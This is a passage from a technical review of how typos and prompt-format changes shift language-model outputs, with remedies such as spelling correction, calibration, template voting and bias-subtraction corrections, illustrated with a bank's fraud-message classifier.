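where g is the gradient of log p(y) at h₀. The change in score is therefore the displacement of the hidden state multiplied by the model's sensitivity in that direction. Nothing in the equation refers to meaning. Two prompts get the same score only if the displacement is zero or at right angles to g, and ordinary training guarantees neither.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the change:

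|change in log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has length 0.05 and the displacement has length 20. The limit on the change is then 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the change is 0.5, and if it is 90 degrees, the change is zero. The change can therefore be small even when the limit is high.

Liu and Chu measured the lengths of the displacement and the gradient in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the displacement between prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose, so the limit never became small enough to keep the scores equal. In an image classifier they trained, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models spread similar inputs apart instead of clustering them.

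The comparison is weaker than it looks because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to unit length before measuring distances, but defined the displacement between prompts as a plain difference. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, which alone would increase the distances between them. The straight-line approximation is also doubtful for displacements as long as 70, and they acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

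In most combinations of model and dataset, typos displaced the hidden state most, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. This ranking is consistent with *Brittlebench*, where typos reduced accuracy much more than rewording did. The hidden-state results for template edits are contradictory. According to the main text, moving tokens out of position displaces the state more than replacing them with synonyms, but an appendix reports the reverse.

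Liu and Chu also report that the average limit rises with PromptSensiScore within each model family, but this is a correlation across only two or three models per family. To test for a cause, they copied the hidden state from one prompt's run into the other's and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5 4B on science questions, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without copying, meaning one prompt made the answer about 12 times as likely as the other did. The difference fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three-quarters.

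This confirms that the difference between the prompts passes through the hidden state, but that result was almost guaranteed. Copying the states at every position would have made the rest of the computation identical and the difference exactly zero. The experiment replaces both the length and the direction of the displacement, so it doesn't show that the length matters rather than the direction. The bank also can't use this method as a remedy, because it has no clean copy of a misspelled message from which to take the state.

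*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio to assess whether the displacements share a direction. At each layer, it divides the squared distance between the average clean state and the average misspelled state by the spread within the two groups. If every typo pushed the state in its own direction, the pushes would largely cancel and the ratio would be small. A large ratio means that typos have a common effect, the perturbation-induced bias, which a correction might subtract.

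### What an unchanged answer can hide

A model can also keep its answer while much of the computation behind it changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined this in 50 open models by splitting the score of the correct answer into contributions from sets of words. The score is v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. They calculate it with every possible combination of words masked, and define the interaction effect of a set S as

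I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

where the sum runs over all subsets S′ of S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible.

Suppose that, for the words "not" and "make" in the bank's fraud message, v is 0.2 with both masked, 0.3 with only "not" visible, 0.1 with only "make" visible and 1.5 with both visible. Their joint effect is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the combination, as expected, since neither word indicates fraud by itself.

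Qin and colleagues recalculated these effects under templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the important effects reversed sign. In their worked cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects still reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Their sensitivity score, which averages the relative changes on a scale from 0 to 2, ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, equivalent to every effect changing by a factor of about 4.5.

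Some of this instability may come from the arithmetic. An eight-word effect is calculated by adding and subtracting 256 separate scores. If a new template shifted each score independently, that effect would vary 16 times as much as a single score, while a two-word effect would vary only twice as much. Qin and colleagues found that effects involving many words were the least stable. The formula also reproduces the model's scores exactly however the model works internally, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model reasons with these word sets.

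Qin and colleagues also found lower sensitivity in instruction-tuned models, in larger models, in dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) and when prompts included worked examples. The evidence for these four factors differs in strength. Adding examples changes only the prompt, so that comparison is a true experiment. Comparing a tuned model with its own base version comes close to one. Dense models differ in training from models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so that comparison is a correlation even with the number of active parameters matched. In all four cases, the improvement was largest for effects that involve few words.

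In *Brittlebench*, which measured something different, worked examples sometimes made performance losses from quotation marks and typos much worse. This seems to conflict with the earlier result for worked examples, but an example in the prompt may well keep capital letters in the template from affecting a model's answers without helping it read a misspelled question.

### Why the margin decides whether the answer flips

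For a one-token answer under greedy decoding, all of these internal changes matter only through their effect on the margin:

new margin = old margin + shift

If the margin is 0.4 and a typo shifts it by 0.5 against the correct answer, the new margin is −0.1 and the answer flips. The same shift reduces a margin of 3 to 2.5, so the answer stays the same. Researchers have to establish where the shift comes from and how large it is.

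The Taylor account applies directly to the margin. Subtracting the equation for "no" from the equation for "yes" gives

shift ≈ (g_yes − g_no) · (h₁ − h₀)

Raising both logits equally doesn't change the answer. Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of their models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a template that adds 2 to the logits of both "yes" and "no" creates a lot of variation without changing any answer.

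Qin and colleagues' score, log(p/(1 − p)), equals the margin when "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, so the interaction effects add up to the margin. Many of these effects can change while their sum stays above zero, so an unstable computation can still produce a stable answer.

Suppose typos shift the margins of the bank's messages by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.8. The table shows the chance of a flip when the average shift is zero and when it is 0.3 downward.

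| Margin on the clean message | Flip chance, average shift 0 | Flip chance, average shift −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31% | 45% |
| 1.3 | 5% | 11% |
| 3.0 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Most flips would therefore come from messages that were difficult for the model even without typos. Typos can also correct some wrong answers, because a wrong answer has a negative margin, and a small favourable shift can make that margin positive if it is close to zero.

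The bank can measure these shifts on its own system using the margins its test protocol already saves. For each message, it subtracts the clean margin from the margin with typos, then looks at the distribution of the differences. It should check whether messages with large clean margins shift by about as much as the others. If they shift more, a large margin offers less protection than the table suggests. A proof for one message would need a firm upper limit on the shift, which margin certificates are meant to provide.

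Margins from two models are not directly comparable. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, its margins and its shifts are both twice as large, and the same answers flip. To compare models, the bank should therefore divide each margin by the typical shift that typos cause in that model.

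## What helps when the model's weights stay as they are?

If the bank leaves the model's parameters alone, it can still change the input text, run the model more than once, or change how it turns the logits into an answer. Each remedy either reduces the shift in the margin or makes a shift less likely to change the answer. Most of them need few resources, but researchers have mostly tested them on altered templates rather than on altered messages, which the bank doesn't control.

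| Remedy | Cost per message | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and spelling correction | Very little, with no model call | The text |
| Self-denoising | One to five extra calls, each writing out a whole text | The text |
| Worked examples | A longer prompt | A few labelled messages |
| Choosing a stable template | None after the search | Labelled messages and the model's answers |
| Accepting only valid labels | None | Logits, or software that can restrict the output |
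| Batch calibration | Almost none, but messages wait for a batch | The probability of each label |
| Combining five templates | Five calls instead of one | Label probabilities, or just the answers for a vote |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | About five extra calls | The probability of each label |

### Cleaning the message

The safest way to clean an input is to remove only characters that carry no meaning, such as repeated spaces or the rows of quotation marks that greatly reduced performance in *Brittlebench*.

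Spelling correction is riskier. A basic corrector replaces any word not in its dictionary with the dictionary word it can reach by inserting, deleting or replacing the fewest letters. If a customer writes "a payment that I did nto make", changing "nto" to "not" takes two replacements, while "to" and "into" are each one edit away. The corrector therefore removes the negation, and the model might have done better with the original typo. If the corrector counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, "not" ties with "to" and "into", but the corrector may still choose the wrong one.

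A corrector can also damage names and codes, which are often correct but missing from its dictionary. It may change the company name "Lyft" to "lift". A rule that changes the letter O beside a digit to a zero repairs the scanned amount "£24O" but corrupts a reference code such as "B4O7", where the O is a letter. Changing one digit of an account number is worse, because the result still looks like an account number. Such errors rarely change a yes-or-no label, but the fraud team needs these details to find the payment. The bank should give the cleaned copy only to the model and send the customer's original text to its staff. The corrector should also skip known names and anything that contains a digit.

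Cleaning is worthwhile only if it corrects more labels than it breaks. In the earlier example, 30% of fraud reports contained typos, which lowered accuracy on those reports by 2 points. A perfect corrector would therefore raise overall accuracy by 0.6 points. If a real corrector achieved that gain but also caused the model to mislabel 1% of the other reports, it would lose 0.7 points and leave the bank slightly worse off. The bank therefore has to test the corrector on clean messages as well as misspelled ones.

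### Asking the model to repair the text

A language model can also repair the text itself, using context that a dictionary lacks. In self-denoising, the model receives a damaged text with a few examples of repairs and writes a corrected version, which then goes into the ordinary prompt. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared self-denoising with other remedies. It tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, a smaller open-weight model, on three two-label tasks covering grammar, sentiment and whether a sentence answers a question.

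They edited only the instructions, using a program that searched for the most harmful changes to letters or words. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy, averaged over both models.

| Remedy | Loss from letter edits (%) | Loss from word swaps (%) | Share of the average loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 | |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 | −16% |
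| Vote over five rewrites | 3.7 | 13.0 | 33% |
| Self-denoising, one pass | 1.6 | 13.0 | 42% |
| Self-denoising, up to five passes | 1.5 | 12.5 | 44% |
| Self-denoising by a retrained model | 3.0 | 7.2 | 59% |

One pass of self-denoising removed about four-fifths of the loss from letter edits but only a quarter of the loss from word swaps, and repeating it added almost nothing. Some of the swapped instructions may have been beyond repair. One instruction in the repair examples originally asked about a pair of sentences, but the damaged version begins "Uncovering whether the made coupling of condemns", which no longer preserves the meaning.

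Perplexity smoothing made results worse. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the method replaces important words with alternatives that make the text less unexpected. It therefore favours common wording even where the original word was unusual but correct. Correcting names carries the same risk. Agrawal and colleagues limited this risk in self-denoising by listing words that the model must not change, such as the task's labels. The bank could add "not" to such a list but can't list every customer's name in advance.

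Self-denoising a template is a one-time job that a proofreader could do just as well. To use it on messages, the bank would have to run it on every one, and the model would have to write out the whole message instead of one word. The study's result for letter edits is encouraging but only indirect evidence that this would work, because the study didn't test damaged messages. No repair can recover information that a speech recognizer has already lost.

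### Worked examples and a stable template

Worked examples show the model what a message looks like and which label it should get. They need no special access but make every prompt longer. Results so far are mixed. Examples made some losses in *Brittlebench* much larger, but they raised scores in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026). That study gave four examples to models without instruction tuning and scored replies from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The average score rose from 0.43 to 0.66 for Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.05 to 0.19 for Llama 3.2 1B. The bank's model already follows instructions, so it would probably gain less.

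Examples can also bias a model. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes earlier work in which models favoured the most common label among the examples or the label of the last one. The bank should therefore include both labels equally often and test the examples in more than one order.

It can also choose a template that keeps answers stable. In January 2026, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, did this for systems that label medical records. Their program measures a prompt's accuracy, makes three paraphrases of it and counts how often the answers flip. A language model then sees the wrong and unstable cases and proposes new prompts. The program keeps the best one and repeats the process, scoring each prompt P by

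J(P) = λ_perf × accuracy − λ_stab × flip rate

They compared searches for accuracy alone (λ_stab = 0) with joint searches, in which both weights were 0.5. There were three tasks: judging whether a record supports a request, judging whether a model's answer is correct, and naming the subtype of multiple sclerosis in a note. The results for the two open-weight models are averages over three runs on 50 examples:

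| Task | Model | Accuracy (%), accuracy-only search | Accuracy (%), joint search | Flips (%), accuracy-only search | Flips (%), joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request supported | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| Request supported | GPT OSS 20B | 65.3 | 64.7 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Answer correct | Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Answer correct | GPT OSS 20B | 58.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 26.2 |
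| Subtype | Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 68.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Subtype | GPT OSS 20B | 87.3 | 88.0 | 17.1 | 15.6 |

Flips fell in eight of nine cases, including those with the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5, by 7 points on average. Accuracy fell in seven, and the average drop over all nine was nearly 4 points. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but the largest improvement in stability is suspicious. On a yes-or-no task, Llama 4 Maverick's flips almost vanished while its accuracy fell to 52.7%. If the two labels were about equally common, a prompt that made the model always say "yes" would have 50% accuracy, no flips and a score of 0.25. That beats both the accuracy-only prompts (0.16) and the prompts that the joint search found (0.246), so the search may have been heading towards a constant answer.

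The bank can prevent this by requiring a minimum accuracy on each label before it compares flip rates. It also needs far more than 50 examples, because with only 50, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Since the bank will freeze its template, it should count flips between clean and altered messages instead of between paraphrased prompts. Once the search is done, it adds no work per message.

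It is less clear whether accuracy and stability have to be pursued separately. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found prompts with similar accuracy but very different flip rates, whereas Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found that higher average performance was associated with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. Both can be true, because a general trend can have exceptions, and the one template the bank chooses could be one of them. *Beyond Magic Words* argues for searching directly for prompts whose paraphrases work well.

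### Accepting only valid labels

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of these remedies in *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested eight open-weight models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models did 33 classification tasks and 19 multiple-choice tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. The researchers varied only the template's format, such as capital letters, separators, spacing and the style of option labels. The baseline prompt contained two worked examples in the same format as the question.

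Part of the study compared greedy decoding, where the program must find an exact label in the reply, with probability ranking, which picks the most probable valid label. The standard deviations below are across formats.

| Model | Accuracy (%), greedy | Accuracy (%), ranking | Standard deviation, greedy | Standard deviation, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 63 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 | 57 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
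| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 | 67 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 66 | 16.0 | 1.5 |

Ranking, also called likelihood scoring, reduced the variation between formats in all eight models and raised accuracy by about 4 points on average. Hua and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about this method because some of their templates required replies that began with words other than the label. In the eight-model study, the worked examples used bare labels, and ranking was compared with a rigid exact match. The bank's template requires a one-word reply, so ranking should suit it.

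However, the software must compare the right tokens. After "Answer:", the natural next token may be the version of "yes" that starts with a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that tokenizing this space differently changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 11%, and recommends keeping the space and the answer letter in one token.

Restricting the output also hides cases where the model would have replied "I can't tell from this message". Those messages would have gone to a person, but ranking gives them a "yes" or "no" instead. The bank can detect these cases by adding up the probabilities of the two labels. If they total only 5%, the model would most likely have produced something else.

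### Batch calibration on the bank's two labels

A template can also make the model favour one label for every message. Batch calibration estimates this bias from a group of messages without knowing their correct labels. It averages the log-probability of each label over the batch and subtracts that average from each message's value. Let the gap be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". With two labels, the method reduces to

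corrected gap = gap − average gap in the batch

and the answer is "yes" if the corrected gap is above zero. Suppose the bank edits its template and the edit lowers every gap by 1.5:

| Message | Correct label | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 13.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | yes | 12.9 | 13.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| C | yes | 12.6 | 13.3 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
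| D | no | 11.2 | 13.7 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| E | no | 11.0 | 13.9 | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| F | no | 10.8 | 13.9 | −3.1 | −1.6 |

Without calibration, the model misses fraud reports B and C. The average gap is −1.5, and subtracting it makes all six labels correct. Any shift that is the same for every message moves the average by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it exactly. This is why the method works well when the template changes.

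Subtracting the average gap does much less for typos in individual messages. If typos lower the gaps of 30% of messages by 0.3, the average falls by only 0.09. Subtracting it then restores less than a third of what the misspelled messages lost and needlessly pushes the clean messages towards "yes". Debiasing addresses that problem more directly by estimating the shift that perturbations cause.

The method also assumes that the batch has a normal mix of labels. If A, B and C arrive without the others, the average gap is −0.17, and the model misses B and C again. If only D, E and F arrive, the average is −2.83, and D's corrected gap of 0.33 makes it a false alarm. The label the model gives a message therefore depends on which other messages arrive with it.

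Larger batches don't fix this if the labels are unbalanced. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for fraud reports and −2 for other messages. Without calibration, the model mislabels 2.3% of each group. If 5% of messages report fraud, the average gap is −1.8, and the calibrated model marks 42% of the other messages as fraud. In a batch of 1,000, that is about 400 false alarms instead of 22. The fraud team most needs the reports after a data breach, when perhaps 80% of a batch reports fraud. The average gap is then 1.2, and the calibrated model misses 21% of the reports.

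Seleznyov and colleagues observed both the benefit and this weakness. On balanced data, batch calibration raised average accuracy above the baseline for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread over 10 formats for six of them. The researchers then resampled each task so that 90% of the examples had the same label. They ranked the methods by the Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between predicted and correct labels and is zero if a model always chooses the most common label.

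| Method | Average rank, balanced labels (1 is best) | Average rank, 90% one label |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Worked examples only | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Averaging over templates | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch calibration did worse than the plain baseline in a test with unbalanced labels, and the bank's labels are even less balanced. In a later poster, Seleznyov and colleagues advise using what is known about the mix of labels. The simplest way for the bank to do this is to calculate the average gap once, on a calibration set with equal numbers of fraud reports and other messages, and subtract that fixed value from every message's gap. In the example above the fixed value is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing on a normal day or after a breach. Each message gets the same label whatever arrives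 with it, and no message has to wait for a batch. The bank would have to repeat the calculation after each template edit.

Sadrieh's thesis describes another calibration method that needs no batch. It gives the model an empty message such as "N/A" and adjusts the scores until both labels are equally likely. The method is a poor fit for the bank, because an empty message does not report fraud, so the right answer is "no".

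### Running the model several times

Averaging over templates means sending each message to the model in several templates and averaging the label probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues used five templates, which at 46 milliseconds per call would take the bank about 230 milliseconds per message. Averaging reduced the spread significantly for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad template can pull the average down. If four templates give "yes" a probability of about 60% and a fifth gives it 3%, the average is below 50% and the answer is "no".

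A majority vote would still answer "yes", by four to one, and it needs only the finished answers. Seleznyov and colleagues tried voting on 10 of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy barely changed. They didn't test voting on the small models, whose spreads were much larger (16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen2.5 7B). The closest evidence for a small model is the Imperial College vote over five rewrites, which reduced the loss caused by damaged instructions from 19% to 14% for Llama 3 8B.

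Voting may help even a bank that has found its best template, because no template is best for every message. In Sadrieh's experiments, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the interaction between template and example. When the best template gets a message wrong, a vote can correct the error if most of the templates get it right. But when a customer misspells a word, all five prompts contain the misspelling, so all five answers may well be wrong.

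Sensitivity-aware decoding also uses repeated runs, but it penalizes labels whose probabilities are unstable. It replaces some of the input's tokens at random, measures how much each label's probability varies, and picks the label with the highest value of

α × probability − (1 − α) × sensitivity

Seleznyov and colleagues set α to 0.7 and replaced 15% of the tokens. Suppose a system with three or more labels gives "fraud" a probability of 0.46 and a sensitivity of 0.10, and gives "complaint" a probability of 0.44 and a sensitivity of 0.02. "Fraud" then scores 0.7 × 0.46 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.292 and "complaint" scores 0.7 × 0.44 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.302, so the answer changes from "fraud" to "complaint".

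This method ranked last in both columns of the table above. The bank would also pay for about five extra calls per message and get nearly the same labels. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, one loses whatever the other gains. Both then vary by the same amount, so the two penalties cancel and the answer doesn't change.

### What retraining adds

Retraining's clearest advantage is accuracy on a task with labelled data. Seleznyov and colleagues retrained their models with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters, on up to 1,000 examples per task in varied formats. Accuracy rose well above that of every other method. Spread barely improved, falling significantly in only one of eight models and rising in another. New combinations of familiar format features made little difference. When the training examples came from a general collection instead of the tested tasks, accuracy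 fell below that of the baseline with two worked examples, so the gain came largely from learning the tasks.

Other training methods do improve stability. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority answer over 4 to 15 versions of each prompt, so nobody has to label anything. Agreement between versions rose by 11.6% on average over 11 datasets, and the F1 score by 8.9%. Sadrieh's thesis reports that resolving conflicts between the training updates from different templates nearly halved the variance for individual examples in models where all the parameters were retrained. Once the bank has paid for training, these methods add nothing to the cost of a message, whereas a five-way vote multiplies that cost for as long as the system runs.

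Even so, much of the problem remains after training. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from unfamiliar tasks. Training on several templates instead of one raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst template from 0.21 to 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, the size the bank uses, several of the methods made the worst template significantly worse. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst template remained at 40% to 57% of performance. The tests changed only the templates, not the users' text, so they don't show that retraining would help the bank with misspelled messages. If the bank has a few thousand labelled messages, retraining could still be worth it for the accuracy alone, but the bank would then need to repeat all its tests on the new model.

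## Can a correction for the average shift restore accuracy?

Retraining adjusts many parameters and usually needs labelled examples. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a much smaller change: measure how far typos or format changes shift the values a model computes, on average, and subtract that shift. They selected the tasks for their main results because perturbations lowered accuracy on them. On those tasks, the correction recovered between half and nearly all of the lost accuracy, depending on the model, but it also lowered accuracy on clean inputs. For altered text, two of the three models would gain more than they lost only if at least about half of all inputs were perturbed.

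### How random changes cause a systematic shift

A module is any part of the network that turns one set of numbers into another. Its perturbation-induced bias is the average difference between its value on perturbed input and its value on clean input:

bias(x) = E[M(x + δ)] − M(x)

Here M is the module, x the clean input, δ a random perturbation, and E the average over perturbations.

Random perturbations that average zero don't change the average output of a linear module, because equal and opposite changes to the input have equal and opposite effects. Language models also contain nonlinear modules, where such perturbations can shift the average output. For example, suppose a module passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its clean input is 0 and perturbations move it to +1 or −1 equally often, the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 instead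 of the clean output of 0. The perturbations from typos probably don't average zero anyway, since typos often break familiar words into fragments and seldom do the reverse.

On one task, Zhou and colleagues examined all 4,096 values that Llama 3.1 8B passes to its final layer. For a large proportion of them, the average under changed formats differed from the clean value. The format changes raised Llama's accuracy on that task by 5.1 points, so an average shift is not necessarily harmful.

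*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* provides independent evidence of a common shift. Misspelled questions moved the hidden state in a shared direction whether or not the model then answered correctly, so the shift isn't merely a sign that the model has failed. Some movement was guaranteed, however, because the direction was defined to point towards the average hidden state for misspelled questions.

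### When subtracting the shift helps

Suppose the bank's model has a gap (the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no") of +1.0 for a clean fraud report and −1.0 for another clean message. The model answers "yes" above zero. Typos can then have four kinds of average effect:

| Effect of typos | Fraud report | Other message | Average shift | Result of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps move towards zero | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | No help, although both answers are less secure |
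| Both gaps fall | +0.2 | −1.8 | −0.8 | Restores both gaps |
| Both gaps rise | +1.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 | Restores both gaps |
| Both gaps move away from zero | +1.8 | −1.8 | 0 | Unnecessary |

Even in the two favourable cases, the subtraction removes only the average shift. Individual typos still move the gap by different amounts, and some will flip the answer.

### A constant correction

The simplest version subtracts the same number b from a module's value for every input:

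M*(x) = M(x) − b

For two labels, this moves the threshold between "yes" and "no", as the bank could do by subtracting a fixed value after a template edit. In the table's second row, subtracting −0.8 adds 0.8 to every gap, including those of clean messages. A clean message with a gap of −0.5 then has a gap of +0.3 and becomes a false alarm.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a constant that improved both accuracy and consistency on perturbed training prompts. They found one in only 7 of 23 combinations of model, two-label task and kind of change. On perturbed test prompts, the constant raised accuracy by 6.5 to 12.8 points in four of these combinations and changed it by about a point or less in the other three. The search needed labels because it used accuracy on the training prompts.

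### A correction that depends on the message

The second version estimates a separate shift for each input from its hidden state x, the list of numbers that enters the final layer:

b(x) = w · x + β

To find w, the bank would run the model on clean messages and on many altered copies of each. For every altered copy it records the hidden state and the amount by which each logit moved from its clean value. Ridge regression then finds weights that predict the movement from the hidden state, with a penalty λ that discourages large weights. The solution is a single formula:

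W = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ ΨᵀF

Each row of Ψ contains the hidden state of one altered copy (and a 1), each row of F contains the corresponding logit shifts, and I is the identity matrix. The formula replaces the many small steps of ordinary training.

With a single number as the hidden state, and without the extra 1, the bank can do the calculation by hand. Suppose two altered messages have states of 1 and 2, typos shifted their gaps by −0.4 and −1.0, and λ is 1. Then

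w = (1 × −0.4 + 2 × −1.0) / (1² + 2² + 1) = −0.4

The predicted shifts are −0.4 and −0.8, which leaves errors of 0 and −0.2. The constant β is −0.1, the midpoint between the largest and smallest errors. If the second message had a clean gap of 1.2 and now has a gap of 0.2, the correction subtracts −0.9 and raises the gap to 1.1.

Using the midpoint minimizes the largest error, but then β depends only on the two most extreme errors among thousands of altered copies. One badly garbled message could therefore shift every corrected answer.

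The messages don't need labels, because the targets are the model's own logits on clean text. The correction is therefore meant to reproduce the model's answers to the unperturbed messages, including its mistakes. If the model misses a cleanly written fraud report, it will probably miss the misspelled copy too.

Because the correction is linear, the bank can build it into the final layer by subtracting w from that layer's weights, which adds no noticeable time per message. For two labels and 4,096 hidden values, this changes about 8,200 of the model's 8 billion weights. The bank avoids full retraining but still has to test the changed model again. The correction also requires reading hidden states and editing the final layer, which open weights allow.

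### How much accuracy came back

Zhou and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, which have no instruction tuning. They used tasks from Natural Instructions, a public collection, such as choosing the right ending for a story and spotting threats in online comments. For each task they took 200 examples and made 200 altered versions of each example. They fitted the correction on 50% of the examples, tested it on 35% and kept the rest for other checks.

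Format changes altered details such as separators and numbering styles. Text changes inserted invisible characters, markup or keyboard typos. The table shows the results of the input-dependent correction. Zhou and colleagues report the mean share recovered, and the other averages are calculated from their results for individual tasks.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Average drop (points) | Mean share recovered (standard deviation) | Share of all lost points recovered |
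|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 6 | 22.9 | 20% (97) | 61% |
| Format | Olmo | 8 | 15.4 | 68% (43) | 69% |
| Format | Qwen | 5 | 17.0 | 93% (6) | 94% |
| Text | Llama | 6 | 17.7 | 66% (31) | 63% |
| Text | Olmo | 7 | 23.0 | 51% (31) | 49% |
| Text | Qwen | 3 | 2.4 | 55% (67) | 93% |

Llama's mean recovery of 20% is misleadingly low because of one task, classifying stereotypes. Format changes lowered its accuracy on that task by only 2.3 points, and the correction lowered it by another 3.9, which counts as a recovery of −170%. The mean over the other five tasks is 58%. The last column is more useful because it gives large losses more weight than small ones.

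Qwen's results for format changes are impressive, since the test used formats absent from the fitting data. Its results for text changes are not very informative, because perturbations barely affected its accuracy on the three tasks and even raised it by half a point on one of them.

The selected tasks make the correction look more widely useful than it is. Zhou and colleagues also published results for Llama on 18 tasks they had filtered out because format changes did little harm or clean accuracy was too low. On these tasks, the correction lowered accuracy on perturbed prompts by an average of 1.4 points. One task lost 24.6 points, and without it the average effect is zero. On another task, format changes had raised accuracy by 4.7 points, and the correction then lowered it by 6.1. The bank should therefore check that typos cause a real drop in accuracy before it corrects for them.

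### The cost on clean inputs

The corrected model applies the correction to every input, including unperturbed ones, so it can make correct answers wrong. Format corrections lowered accuracy on unperturbed inputs by about 3 to 4 points on average. Text corrections lowered it by 13.4 points for Llama and 11.4 for Olmo, but only 1.0 for Qwen.

The results behind these averages vary widely. With text changes, Llama lost no clean accuracy on one question-answering task but lost 36.3 points on another, where accuracy on perturbed prompts rose by only 2.3 points. The test had only 70 clean examples per task, so one answer is worth about 1.4 points. This makes small differences uncertain, but it can't explain a 36-point loss.

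To control the cost, Zhou and colleagues add a second penalty to the regression:

α‖Ψ_c W‖²

The rows of Ψ_c contain the hidden states of clean prompts, so Ψ_c W is the correction those prompts would receive. A positive α makes that correction smaller, while a negative α makes the regression rely more on features of the clean prompts, which may help when the correction has damaged other features.

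They tried several values of α on four tasks with format changes. On one task, a positive α removed a 3.8-point loss on clean prompts and kept the full 29.3-point gain on perturbed prompts. On another, only negative values removed the clean loss. But these comparisons used a separate set of 30 examples per task, so one answer changes accuracy by about 3 points, and the choice of α could easily reflect noise. On a third task, clean accuracy changed by +10.0 points at α = −0.05, −33.3 at −0.01 and +3.3 at zero, and nothing in the method explains such jumps. The bank would need a much larger calibration set to choose α, and separate messages for the final test. The experiment also did not cover text changes, where the loss of clean accuracy was largest.

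### Does training with labels do better?

If the bank has labels, it can train a LoRA adapter to remove the shift instead. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Qwen with format changes by training an adapter in one layer on clean and perturbed prompts. They conclude that LoRA is an effective correction when labels are available, and that adding the ridge correction may improve the result. Their comparison covers a few tasks and focuses on how many answers they could certify, so the bank can't use it to determine which method would give more correct labels.

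This is compatible with the result from Seleznyov and colleagues, whose LoRA training with varied formats narrowed the spread for only one of eight models. The two studies measured different things, and training can raise accuracy under every format while leaving the gap between the best and the worst unchanged. Sadrieh and Štefánik found one reason that gap is hard to narrow. When they calculated the training update for each template separately, the updates pushed 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions.

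They also tested a training method that penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities under different templates. In both Llama models, this made the outputs more alike than any other method did on data from the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues fitted and tested each correction on a single task, so their results don't show whether a correction would work on another task. That doesn't matter for a bank with a single task, but the bank would probably need to fit a new correction if it added a third label or started sorting a different kind of message.

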